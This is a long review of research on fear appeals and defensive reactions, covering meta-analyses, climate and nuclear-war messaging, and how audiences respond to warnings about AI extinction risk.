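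The results vary widely around the average. In one small group of previously vaccinated students in Leventhal's tetanus experiment, the more frightening message did worse by 2.58 standard deviations, an effect too large to take at face value. Excluding that group doesn't change the conclusion, though. The simple average of all 21 results is −0.06, and it becomes 0.06 when the group is left out.

Chu's roundworm experiment is among the 21, and it bears directly on Witte's model because he varied how effective the drug was said to be. Her model predicts that the most frightening talk would do worst among children who heard that the drug worked poorly. Instead, it did much better than the moderate talk among those children (d = 1.06). The difference was −0.18 among children who heard that the drug was moderately effective and 0.36 among those who heard that it was very effective. No theory predicts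 that pattern, and some of it may be chance. But the low-efficacy comparison alone included over 200 children, and the extra fear made them more willing to accept a poor remedy, perhaps because even a weak drug seemed better than having worms.

Fear and persuasion may still be related by a curve within each person. Bigsby and Albarracín point to recent studies that found such a curve when they followed the same people's fear over time, instead of comparing frightened people with calmer ones. Each person may become less receptive once their own fear gets too high, but comparisons between people could still show a straight line if those who are easily frightened are easier to persuade in general.

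In Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, 89 of the 248 samples involved a message about death. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die first try to stop thinking about it, for instance by refuting the information that reminded them. Later they try to bolster their self-esteem and pursue long-term goals. If so, a message that mentions death should persuade people less on the day they hear it than afterwards.

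| When researchers measured the outcome | Message mentioned death | Message did not |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.16 (70 samples) | 0.34 (124 samples) |
| 1 to 14 days later | 0.79 (5 samples) | 0.02 (18 samples) |
| More than 14 days later | 0.35 (14 samples) | 0.46 (13 samples) |

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that the data did not support the theory because the confidence intervals overlapped. This test is strict, since two averages can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap slightly. When effects were measured on the same day, messages that mentioned death were about half as effective as those that didn't. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. But the researchers made many comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance, and they report that a regression analysis led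 them to the same conclusions. The large effect after a few days comes from only five samples.

They also examined messages that mentioned death while asking people to give up something that flatters them, such as a tan. These messages had an average effect of −0.11, the only negative average among the categories they report. The interval, from −0.41 to 0.18, includes zero, so they had no good grounds for calling this a backfire. Still, a backfire is hardest to rule out for this kind of message, and the threat to self-esteem may matter as much as the fear of death.

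### The one pooled estimate of defensiveness

Witte and Mike Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) differs in also covering defensive responses (avoidance, denial and reactance). According to its abstract, people were most defensive after messages that combined strong fear with low efficacy. An abridged French version, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), gives the correlations below, each averaged across the relevant experiments.

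| Relationship | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Stronger fear appeal and defensive responses | 0.20 |
| Stronger fear appeal and attitudes in line with the advice | 0.14 |
| Stronger fear appeal and intentions in line with the advice | 0.11 |
| Stronger fear appeal and behaviour in line with the advice | 0.15 |
| Higher efficacy in the message and defensive responses | −0.11 |
| Defensive responses and acceptance of the advice | −0.18 |

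(The French text prints the fifth figure as "−11", which must be a slip, since a correlation can't be lower than −1.)

Stronger fear appeals made people more likely to take the advice but also more defensive, and the effect on defensiveness was slightly larger. This explains how Tannenbaum and colleagues could find no backfire even if many people had reacted badly. The negative correlation in the last row shows that defensive people tended to accept less of the advice, but it is so weak that plenty of people must have been defensive and still accepted the advice, or done neither.

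The correlation of −0.11 between efficacy and defensiveness is the closest thing to a pooled test of whether low efficacy increases derogation. It supports the model, but it is small. If half of an audience read a high-efficacy message and half a low-efficacy one, about 46% of the first group and 54% of the second would be more defensive than the typical person. A campaigner might care about that difference, but it is too small to explain why one warning meets with general hostility and another with none.

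The measure also combines avoidance with more hostile reactions, so the correlation might mostly reflect avoidance, with little or no derogation of the message. It might also partly reflect reasonable criticism of poor advice.

The finding reported in the abstract also does not show that threat and efficacy combine in the way Witte's model requires. The model predicts that a poor remedy makes people defensive only if they take the danger seriously. But people who take the danger seriously and are offered a poor remedy would also be the most defensive if threat and efficacy had separate effects that added up, as these invented scores on a five-point scale illustrate.

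| Message | Separate effects | Witte's model |
|---|---|---|
| Minor danger, good remedy | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Minor danger, poor remedy | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Serious danger, good remedy | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Serious danger, poor remedy | 2.8 | 2.8 |

In the first column of scores, a poor remedy annoys people as much when the danger is trivial as when it is serious, which suggests irritation with bad advice. In the second, it annoys them only when they have something to fear. The correlation of −0.11 can't distinguish these patterns because it averages over the messages about minor dangers, where the two differ.

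Allen and Witte tested whether threat and efficacy interacted in how well the messages persuaded people, and found no significant interaction. They suggest that they may have had too few studies to detect one, and a test of the specific pattern their model predicts was significant. But when the remedy was poor, messages about a serious danger persuaded people more than messages about a minor one, which Allen and Witte had not expected. Bigsby and Albarracín add that this part of the work used a standard analysis of variance instead of one designed for meta-analysis. Allen and Witte still advise campaigners that strong fear appeals are effective only with equally strong efficacy messages, but their results support the milder advice that strong fear appeals work better with such messages.

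### Whether fear is the link

The same meta-analysis contains a hint that felt fear is not the main reason why strong fear appeals make people defensive. Messages designed to be more frightening had a correlation of 0.30 with how afraid people said they were. If such messages made people defensive only by frightening them, the chain rule that Boster and Mongeau used for persuasion would apply here as well:

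r(message, defensiveness) = r(message, fear) × r(fear, defensiveness)

0.20 = 0.30 × 0.67

Felt fear would then have to correlate 0.67 with defensiveness. That is implausibly high, since even finding a warning exaggerated and finding it manipulative were less closely correlated among Hall and colleagues' smokers. More likely, strong fear appeals also make people defensive for reasons other than fear, perhaps because they find gruesome pictures crude or bossy. The averages come from different sets of experiments, so the calculation is only suggestive.

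The corresponding figure for efficacy is more believable. Describing a more effective or easier response correlated at 0.36 with believing that the response was effective or easy. If such messages reduced defensiveness only by changing those beliefs, perceived efficacy would have to correlate at about −0.31 with defensiveness.

This agrees with the Covid survey by Roberto and colleagues, which measured message derogation separately from avoidance and found that derogation was linked to low perceived efficacy but not to fear. They describe the evidence for the danger control half of Witte's model as fairly consistent and the evidence for the fear control half as mixed.

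Most experiments cannot show whether fear links low efficacy to derogation because they did not measure fear. Researchers measured it in only 71 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis. The fear appeals raised fear by one standard deviation on average in those samples, but nobody knows how many people in the other 177 were frightened enough for fear control to be possible.

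Threatening messages about road safety seem to frighten drivers more than they persuade them. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, combined 13 experiments and found that such messages had a strong effect on fear, with a correlation of 0.64. But in the 27 samples on driving safety that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, fear appeals had an average effect on persuasion of 0.11, not distinguishable from zero. The model would explain this as frightened drivers managing their fear instead of changing how they drive. But a driver might also be appalled by footage of a crash and sincerely believe that he drives too well to cause one. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to ask drivers what they thought of the film.

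### What recent experiments measured

Interest in fear appeals grew during the pandemic, but much of the new work again concerned acceptance. The systematic review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* found 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear appeals generally had favourable effects on how people sought, processed and shared information, and on their attitudes and intentions. The only study that measured behaviour found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people had the vaccine.

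*Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* describes an experiment with a suitable design for testing Witte's model. After two pilot studies with students, the researchers recruited women from the community and randomly assigned them to read an article about Covid that varied in both threat and efficacy. They predicted the interaction that the model implies, but the outcomes they measured were the women's intentions to take precautions and their interpretation bias, a tendency to read ambiguous situations as threatening. Neither outcome would show whether a woman who intended to wear a mask also thought the article was scaremongering.

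Source derogation is even harder to find in this research than message derogation. Tannenbaum and colleagues wanted to test whether fear appeals work better when they come from a trusted institution or a friend than from a company with something to gain. They couldn't, because most studies gave too little detail about the supposed sender, and many of the messages were public service announcements from similar senders. Someone who reads an unsigned leaflet in a laboratory has nobody in particular to accuse of lying, so these experiments could miss attacks on the messenger even if helplessness commonly provokes them.

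## Threats that no individual can avert: climate change and nuclear war

Nobody can stop climate change or a nuclear war by acting alone, in the way that a smoker can quit or a student can use condoms. A warning about either danger may therefore leave most of its audience convinced that the threat is serious and that they can do nothing about it, and Witte's model predicts fear control when people hold both beliefs. People can still vote, protest or write to their representatives, but whether they think such political action is worthwhile depends on several beliefs that a questionnaire about condoms does not need to cover.

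### Four beliefs about political action

Hart and Feldman (2016), in *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*, separate three efficacy beliefs, borrowing partly from Witte and partly from political science. Internal efficacy is a person's belief that she understands the issue and can take political action on it. External efficacy is her belief that officials will respond. Response efficacy here is her belief that a policy would reduce the danger if the government adopted it. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can avert a danger its members cannot avert alone. It also requires her to think that enough other people will join in.

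Suppose that Ruth, a retired lawyer who dreads nuclear war, reads an appeal to campaign for a disarmament treaty.

| Belief | Ruth's view |
|---|---|
| I can take political action | "I've written to senators and run public meetings all my life." |
| Officials will respond | "Mine has never changed his mind because of a letter." |
| The policy would work | "The other side would probably cheat." |
| Enough others will join | "I'd be lucky to get six people in the room." |

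Ruth has plenty of self-efficacy, since she can easily do what the appeal asks. Witte's model could still classify her as low in efficacy, because she doubts that writing to her senator would achieve anything, but it would combine three different doubts into one score. Suppose she sees a 20% chance that enough people will join, a 30% chance that the government will then give way, and a 50% chance that the treaty will then prevent a war. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is

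0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03

or 3%. An expert who convinced her that the treaty was certain to work would raise this only to 6%, because she would still expect few people to join and the government to ignore them.

Believing that other people will take part can also discourage action. If Ruth thought that a million people were about to march, she might reasonably decide that they could manage without her.

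### Collective efficacy in Namibia

Witte helped extend her own model in this direction. Ferrara and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which Rachel Smith, Merissa Ferrara and Witte interviewed 400 people living near a mission hospital in Andara, Namibia, to learn what made people willing to take in someone with HIV or a child orphaned by AIDS.

They added a social threat, the stigma attached to people with HIV, to the physical threat of the disease. They also added collective efficacy, which here means a person's confidence that the community could mobilise resources to help those affected. A villager might feel able to raise an orphan but hesitate if she expected no help from her neighbours.

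Among people who did not feel threatened by HIV itself, those who thought their group stigmatised the disease but could mobilise resources were more likely to expect that they and their group would adopt orphans. Their confidence that they could resist social pressure did not predict their willingness to support people with HIV. Oddly, the more people themselves stigmatised HIV, the more willing they said they were to help. Ferrara and colleagues take this as a sign that the threat of stigma can have good effects, but people who stigmatise HIV may also want to sound generous to an interviewer.

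The study shows that confidence in a group can matter separately from confidence in oneself. But it measured willingness to help, not derogation, and did not test a warning. Caring for orphans also differs from disarmament because each family in a village can do some good even if no other family helps, while a disarmament campaign that attracts only six people may do none.

### Catastrophe and belief in a just world

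*Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) reports the climate experiment most often cited as evidence that frightening messages backfire. Feinberg and Willer proposed that dire warnings threaten a deeply held belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. If climate change will ruin the lives of children who did nothing to cause it, the world is not just, and a person can keep believing in a just world by deciding that climate change is not real.

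In the first of two experiments, people rated their agreement with statements such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice". They then read a news article that opened with data from the United Nations climate panel. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, half the articles ended by describing apocalyptic consequences and half by describing possible solutions, such as technology to reduce carbon emissions. Among people who believed strongly in a just world, the catastrophic ending increased scepticism about climate change and the hopeful ending reduced it. The endings did not have these effects on people with a weak belief in a just world.

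This resembles what fear control predicts, but one group read more about disaster and the other read more about technology, so the extra scepticism could have come from the additional threat, the missing solution or both. The explanation also concerns a view of the world rather than fear. A calm person who believes that people get what they deserve could reject the catastrophic article because it conflicts with that belief.

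The second experiment tried to change people's belief in a just world instead of measuring it. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes how 45 people unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" or "Often, justice will not prevail", then watched two videos that warned about climate change. Those who had unscrambled the sentences about justice prevailing were 29% more sceptical afterwards. Everyone saw the warnings, so this experiment doesn't show whether offering a solution would have helped.

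Both experiments measured scepticism about climate change, which is denial of the danger, not derogation of the message or of the scientists behind it.

The result is also statistically weak because the experiment had only 45 people in two groups. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, roughly three times the average effect of fear appeals in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis. Feinberg and Willer joined two colleagues in planning a better test. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), they called the original studies underpowered, noted that public opinion had shifted since, and proposed several replications with 6,860 participants in total.

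Later work by Feinberg, Willer and many others gives further reason for caution about famous climate messages. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) describes five replication studies with 3,216 participants, which found only limited evidence that three highly cited strategies were persuasive. The researchers then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten changed more than one attitude, by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly. The study measured attitudes and behaviour, but not opinions of the message or its source.

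The evidence that frightening climate messages work has not held up perfectly either. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated their 2018 experiment, in which a threatening message had made young adults see climate change as riskier and intend to do more about it. Using the same materials and a similar sample, they found neither effect. A message with no reliable effect gives little support to either side of the argument about fear appeals.

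### Threats and remedies on television news

Ordinary news coverage of climate change might make people defensive, if hearing about a danger without a remedy has that effect. In a 2014 study, Sol Hart and Lauren Feldman examined 440 transcripts of climate stories that the American networks ABC, CBS and NBC broadcast between 2005 and 2011. According to the University of Michigan's *Network news climate change stories rarely report both impact, action*, about 60% of the broadcasts mentioned the effects of climate change and 59% mentioned something that people or governments could do about it, but only 23% mentioned both.

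About 37% of broadcasts described effects without mentioning any action. Broadcasts that discussed effects were less likely than others to discuss action. If they had been equally likely to do so, about 35% of all broadcasts would have included both, which is more than actually did.

Even the stories that covered action may not have encouraged anyone. They usually presented it as a conflict between politicians and interested groups over whether to do anything. Hart thought this would suggest to viewers that the government was unlikely to respond. About a third of the broadcasts discussed whether a policy would work. The broadcasts rarely discussed whether citizens could take part or whether officials would listen, and they more often mixed encouraging information with discouraging information than presented it alone. Hart and Feldman report that a later study of leading American newspapers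 found a similar pattern.

These figures describe what the networks broadcast, not how viewers reacted. Someone who saw a report only about melting ice one night might have seen a report on solar panels the night before. To connect the coverage to hostility towards journalists or scientists, a researcher would need to measure what viewers thought of them.

### Telling people that political action is futile

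Hart and Feldman followed their count with two experiments that came closer to testing fear control. In the first, *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism* (Feldman and Hart, 2015), they gave 425 American adults one of four news articles. One described only the severe effects expected from climate change. Each of the other three also described a government plan to cut carbon pollution from power plants, and claimed either that citizens could easily comment on it, that officials would take their comments seriously, or that the plan would work.

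People who read only about the effects were less hopeful, averaging 3.23 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.81, 3.99 and 4.24 for readers of the three articles with efficacy information. They were not significantly angrier, although Witte expects helpless people to get angry. Their intentions to campaign or to comment on the plan were no weaker either. Across the whole sample, more frightened people were more inclined to take part in climate activism, the opposite of what Feldman and Hart had predicted.

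Reading that the plan would work made moderates less afraid but seemed to make conservatives more afraid. Perhaps the conservatives began to take climate change more seriously, or perhaps the plan itself alarmed them, as solution aversion would suggest. Participants reported how fearful they had felt while reading but were not asked what they feared. The anger question had the same limitation, since a person could be angry at polluters, the government or the journalist. Neither question measured derogation. The article without a remedy was also only about a third as long as the others.

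The 2016 experiment gave some people negative efficacy information, which researchers rarely do with health warnings. Hart and Feldman randomly assigned 1,426 Americans to read nothing or to read one of six versions of a story about heat waves, floods and other effects of climate change. Each version was either encouraging or discouraging about one of the three beliefs. A discouraging version stated that many Americans find it hard to take political action, that the government is not responding to the public, or that its policies are unlikely to prevent the damage.

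Like Ruth, people who read no story doubted that the government would listen. On a 7-point scale, they averaged 3.35 for that belief, compared with 4.51 for their own ability to take part and 4.74 for whether laws would work. The stories changed these beliefs little. The encouraging story about citizens' abilities raised the average for ability to take part to 4.87, and the discouraging story about the government lowered the average for whether it would listen to 3.02. No other story reliably changed the belief it addressed.

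Hart and Feldman then estimated how much each story changed people's intention to take actions such as protesting, donating and signing petitions. They separated the effect each story had by changing the three beliefs from its direct effect. The sum of their estimates is roughly each story's total effect, on a 7-point scale, compared with reading nothing.

| Subject of the story | Direct effect | Effect through the three beliefs | Total |
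|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens can easily take part | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Citizens find it hard to take part | 0.26 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| The government listens | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| The government does not listen | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| The policy will work | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| The policy is unlikely to work | 0.23 | −0.09 | 0.14 |

The discouraging stories slightly weakened people's intentions through their beliefs, as the theory implies, but the direct effects more than made up for it, so none of the three stories left people less inclined to act than reading nothing did. For two of the three beliefs, the discouraging story had a slightly higher total effect than the encouraging one. The standard errors of the direct effects were about 0.12, so most of these differences could be chance, and some readers may simply have reacted to the description of floods and heat waves.

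This is some evidence against the idea that people withdraw when they learn that a collective danger is hard to avert. The evidence is not strong, because reading one short article barely changed how helpless people felt. Hart and Feldman also measured only beliefs about efficacy and intended political action, not whether people attacked the message or the messenger.

### Large tests of climate messages

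In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) compared interventions across 63 countries. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data, reports 59,508 eligible participants and 11 interventions suggested by experts. One intervention aroused negative emotions about the consequences of climate change, and another asked people to write to a member of a future generation about what they were doing for the climate.

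In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) found that the results depended on the outcome measured. The negative message was the most effective at getting people to share climate information on social media, and the letter at increasing support for climate policy. No intervention increased the effort people put into a task that planted trees.

Someone who thought a frightening message was propaganda would be unlikely to share it, except to mock it, so the sharing result makes widespread hostility to such messages less likely, though it does not rule out hostility from a minority. Sharing is also a poor guide to whether people are controlling the danger or their fear, because a worried person can share a post, feel she has done her part and think no more about it. The main outcomes were belief, policy support, sharing and tree planting, none of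 which measures derogation.

Goldwert and colleagues thought these tests had focused too much on what individuals do alone. They cite research in which presenting climate solutions as individual actions made people feel helpless and worry that others would not do their share. A practical tip can therefore fail as efficacy information if the reader doubts that it makes any difference. A woman who hears that the ice caps are melting and that she should eat less beef may believe she can do so but think the step is far too small to matter. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), another comparison of many strategies, found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour.

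In their own experiment, Goldwert and colleagues assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 interventions or to a control group. The most consistently effective intervention combined descriptions of successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's work on American climate legislation, with a promise that taking part would make people happier. It increased public advocacy by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6. Public advocacy was a combined measure of actions such as joining a climate group or attending a march. Follow-up analyses suggested that the intervention worked mainly by strengthening people's belief that their efforts could succeed, although the promise of happiness also mattered.

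This is the best evidence that collective efficacy can get people to act on a danger they cannot avert alone. Many of the outcomes were commitments, however, which people do not always keep. Participants could also write a real letter to their representative, which the researchers then delivered. A message that presented environmental protection as patriotic increased letter-writing the most. Only a quarter of participants responded when the researchers contacted them two weeks later, too few to show whether any of the effects lasted.

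Another intervention paired frightening predictions about storms, droughts and food supplies with a hopeful question about whether climate action would make the world fairer. It did not rank first on any of the four main outcomes. No group received the predictions without the question, so the experiment cannot show what the question added. The advocacy outcomes do not show whether anyone thought the predictions were exaggerated.

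An experiment with parents suggests another reaction that these averages could miss. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) described two possible futures for 2050 to American parents, one with little climate action and one with a great deal. Some parents read the descriptions in a plain report. Others read letters written by an AI system in the voice of someone living in 2050. For some of them, that person was their own child, grown up. The letters increased parents' empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations. The letters also made the better future seem less likely to parents.

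The researchers analysed only the 1,654 parents who had opened both futures, out of 2,422 who were eligible. If equal numbers received each format, about 82% of the parents given the plain report opened both, compared with 64% of those given a stranger's letter and 59% of those given a letter from their child. Some parents may have stopped because they could not bear to read about their own child in a ruined world, which would be defensive avoidance. Others may have found the letters long or silly. The analysis therefore left out the parents most likely to have reacted defensively. The researchers did ask whether the letter seemed realistic, which is closer to measuring message derogation than anything in the larger experiments.

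### *The Day After*

An ordinary person can do even less about nuclear war than about climate change. Insulating a house reduces emissions by a tiny amount, but no similar private action helps prevent a nuclear exchange.

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet missiles strike Kansas and Missouri and the survivors slowly die of radiation sickness. About 100 million people watched. The film ended with text expressing the hope that it would inspire nations, their peoples and their leaders to find a way to avert such a war, but it gave viewers nothing specific to do. It was therefore close to a pure example of a frightening message without efficacy information.

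The film provoked attacks on its makers. Conservative critics called it propaganda for the nuclear freeze, a campaign for both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons. But some of them attacked it before it was broadcast, so they were not trying to relieve a fear caused by watching it. They supported nuclear deterrence and expected the film to turn the public against it. Their objection resembles solution aversion more than fear control, because they rejected the warning because of the policy it seemed to favour.

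Opinion polls taken shortly before and after the broadcast found little change in Americans' views on nuclear policy. Several different reactions could explain this. Viewers might have been terrified but then put the film out of their minds, or seen no connection between their terror and any particular weapons programme. Many might also have already been so afraid of nuclear war that the film did little to increase their fear.

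Existing fear can affect how people respond to a warning. Ferrara and colleagues describe an experiment in Namibia in which Nithya Muthusamy and two colleagues gave 434 university students different messages about HIV, some with graphic photographs of people dying of AIDS. Most students were "terrified" of the disease even without a message, and the photographs did not make them significantly more afraid. The frightening messages had little effect on their attitudes to condoms, their intentions or their behaviour, but they did not backfire either. These students could protect themselves from HIV, so people who have no protection may react differently. Still, a warning that does not make people more afraid cannot cause much new fear control.

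To test the theory on viewers of *The Day After*, a researcher would have had to measure their fear and their confidence in political action before the broadcast, then ask afterwards whether they thought ABC had exaggerated the danger or tried to manipulate them. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would not have been enough, because people who found the subject too distressing could watch something else. ABC also followed the film with a live discussion in which the Secretary of State, George Shultz, defended the government's existing policy for preventing nuclear war as effective. Viewers who stayed for the discussion and disbelieved him could then direct their anger at him.

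## What AI extinction warnings ask of the public, and how audiences respond

People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction fear that AI systems will escape human control, or that someone will use them to do harm on a similar scale. A reader who takes this danger seriously but sees no way for governments or companies to avert it meets both of Witte's conditions for fear control. Whether she sees a way to avert it depends partly on what the warning contains.

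### The remedies in four warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) quotes it in full. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

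The statement doesn't explain how AI might kill everyone, what would reduce the risk or who should act. It omits efficacy information but doesn't suggest that action is futile, since the word "mitigating" implies that something would help. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war might reassure some readers, who think of vaccines and arms treaties, but remind others of two more dangers they can do nothing about.

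*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Many more people will have seen the title than read the book. The title implies a remedy, that nobody builds it, but this would fail if one company built it while all the others refrained, and the title includes no action for the reader to take.

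*Pacing the Frontier* is an open letter from July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories include senior executives, and that it asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter warns that AI research may soon become automated and then advance faster than people can understand or control, but it doesn't mention extinction.

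The letter is the most specific of these warnings about who should act, but it is also discouraging, because it explains that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone and that the tools for slowing everyone down together do not yet exist. An Axios headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from mutual restraint but anyone who holds back alone loses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the letter, and if he can't slow AI down by himself, readers may well wonder what they could do.

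The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit organisation, introduced a call to prohibit superintelligence that gives the public more of a role. Under the text given in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the ban would last until scientists broadly agree that its development "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed the call.

| Warning | Danger | Remedy | Who must act | What an ordinary reader can do |
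|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS statement | Extinction | Unspecified "mitigating" | Not stated | Nothing stated |
| Title of the book | Everyone dies | Nobody builds superintelligence | Anyone able to build it | Nothing stated |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | AI development outruns human control | Tools for slowing development | The US government, with other countries | Nothing stated |
| Call for a prohibition | Implied but not stated | A ban with two conditions for lifting it | Not stated | Sign |

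Signing takes a minute, so people have no reason to doubt that they can do it. They can also see from the number of signatures that others have joined in. But the count doesn't show whether any government will listen or whether a ban would hold, and Ruth, the retired lawyer, had those same doubts about the disarmament treaty. Writing to their legislators would give people a more direct route to a decision, but they could have the same doubts about it.

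### Why the remedies are vague

A warning with many signatories has to describe a remedy they can all accept. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi praises *Pacing the Frontier* for doing this. He points out that the letter calls for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, uses "pace" instead of "pause", and doesn't state the full extent of the danger. People who disagree about how bad things are, or who would oppose a pause today, could therefore still sign. This vagueness may also limit solution aversion, because readers can't easily object to a policy the letter doesn't describe.

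Soares dislikes the letter for nearly the same reasons. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he calls it "softpedaling" and goes through it clause by clause. When the letter suggests that extra time would let society develop security measures and strengthen oversight, Soares asks what good security measures would do against machines that can improve themselves. He complains that the phrase leaves readers feeling that ordinary techniques can solve the problem.

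In Witte's terms, Soares accuses the letter of raising perceived efficacy by offering a remedy that won't work. If he is right about AI, following Witte's advice to emphasise the remedy would mislead people, but if he is wrong, his criticism discourages them from supporting measures that might help. Either way, his comments contain negative efficacy information about security measures, though he still thinks one remedy is available, which is not to build the machines.

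Warnings could also offer evidence that public pressure works. *Effective AI Outreach*, an essay that argues for more public communication about AI, claims that institutions changed course on the gravest risks because public sentiment changed first. Its examples include Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the American nuclear freeze movement. The essay may give these movements too much credit, since governments had other reasons to negotiate over weapons. But the most consistently effective message in Goldwert and colleagues' climate experiment included descriptions of successful campaigns, and none of the four AI warnings describes such a campaign.

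### Whether the warnings make people more worried

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks from AI, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would differ as little as possible between groups.

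Hoes and Gilardi tested the common criticism that extinction warnings distract people from problems AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. The table shows how much the catastrophic headlines changed people's ratings compared with reading nothing. The researchers adjusted the p-values because testing many hypotheses makes some chance findings likely.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
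|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
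| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read the catastrophic headlines thought AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only sign that the headlines distracted them from present harms was the lower rating for the impact of those harms in the second experiment, which did not recur in the third. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that this counts against a simple version of the distraction argument. It adds that extinction warnings might still affect research funding or what regulators focus on, effects that a survey of individuals can't detect.

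The experiments also bear on fear control, although Hoes and Gilardi did not design them to test it. If most readers had defended themselves by deciding that the danger was imaginary, their average rating of it should have fallen, but it rose by 0.28 points. There could still have been a hostile minority. If one reader in ten had become a full point more dismissive, the other nine would have needed to move an average of only 0.42 points in the opposite direction to produce the same overall rise.

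Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, including support for a petition and general feelings towards AI. They did not ask whether readers thought the headlines were exaggerated or manipulative, or whether readers believed anything could prevent a catastrophe.

Participants in every group also rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi likewise said that people worry much more about present risks than about catastrophe. Many of these readers may therefore not have been worried enough for fear control to begin.

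Readers' concern also depends on how a warning presents the victims. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the US, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI and rated their concern before and after. Every story increased concern, and stories about an identifiable person increased it more than stories about numbers of victims. The researchers attribute the difference to vividness. A warning about extinction can't easily use this technique, because everyone would be a victim and a story about one person may not convey that scale.

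### An audience at Harvard

The public event that Kestin and Soares studied was closer than an online survey to how people normally encounter these arguments. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about the book for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

About 180 people came, and 89 filled in an anonymous survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more.

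| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had never heard of the arguments. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have appreciated the counterarguments better, but only two experts changed their answers.

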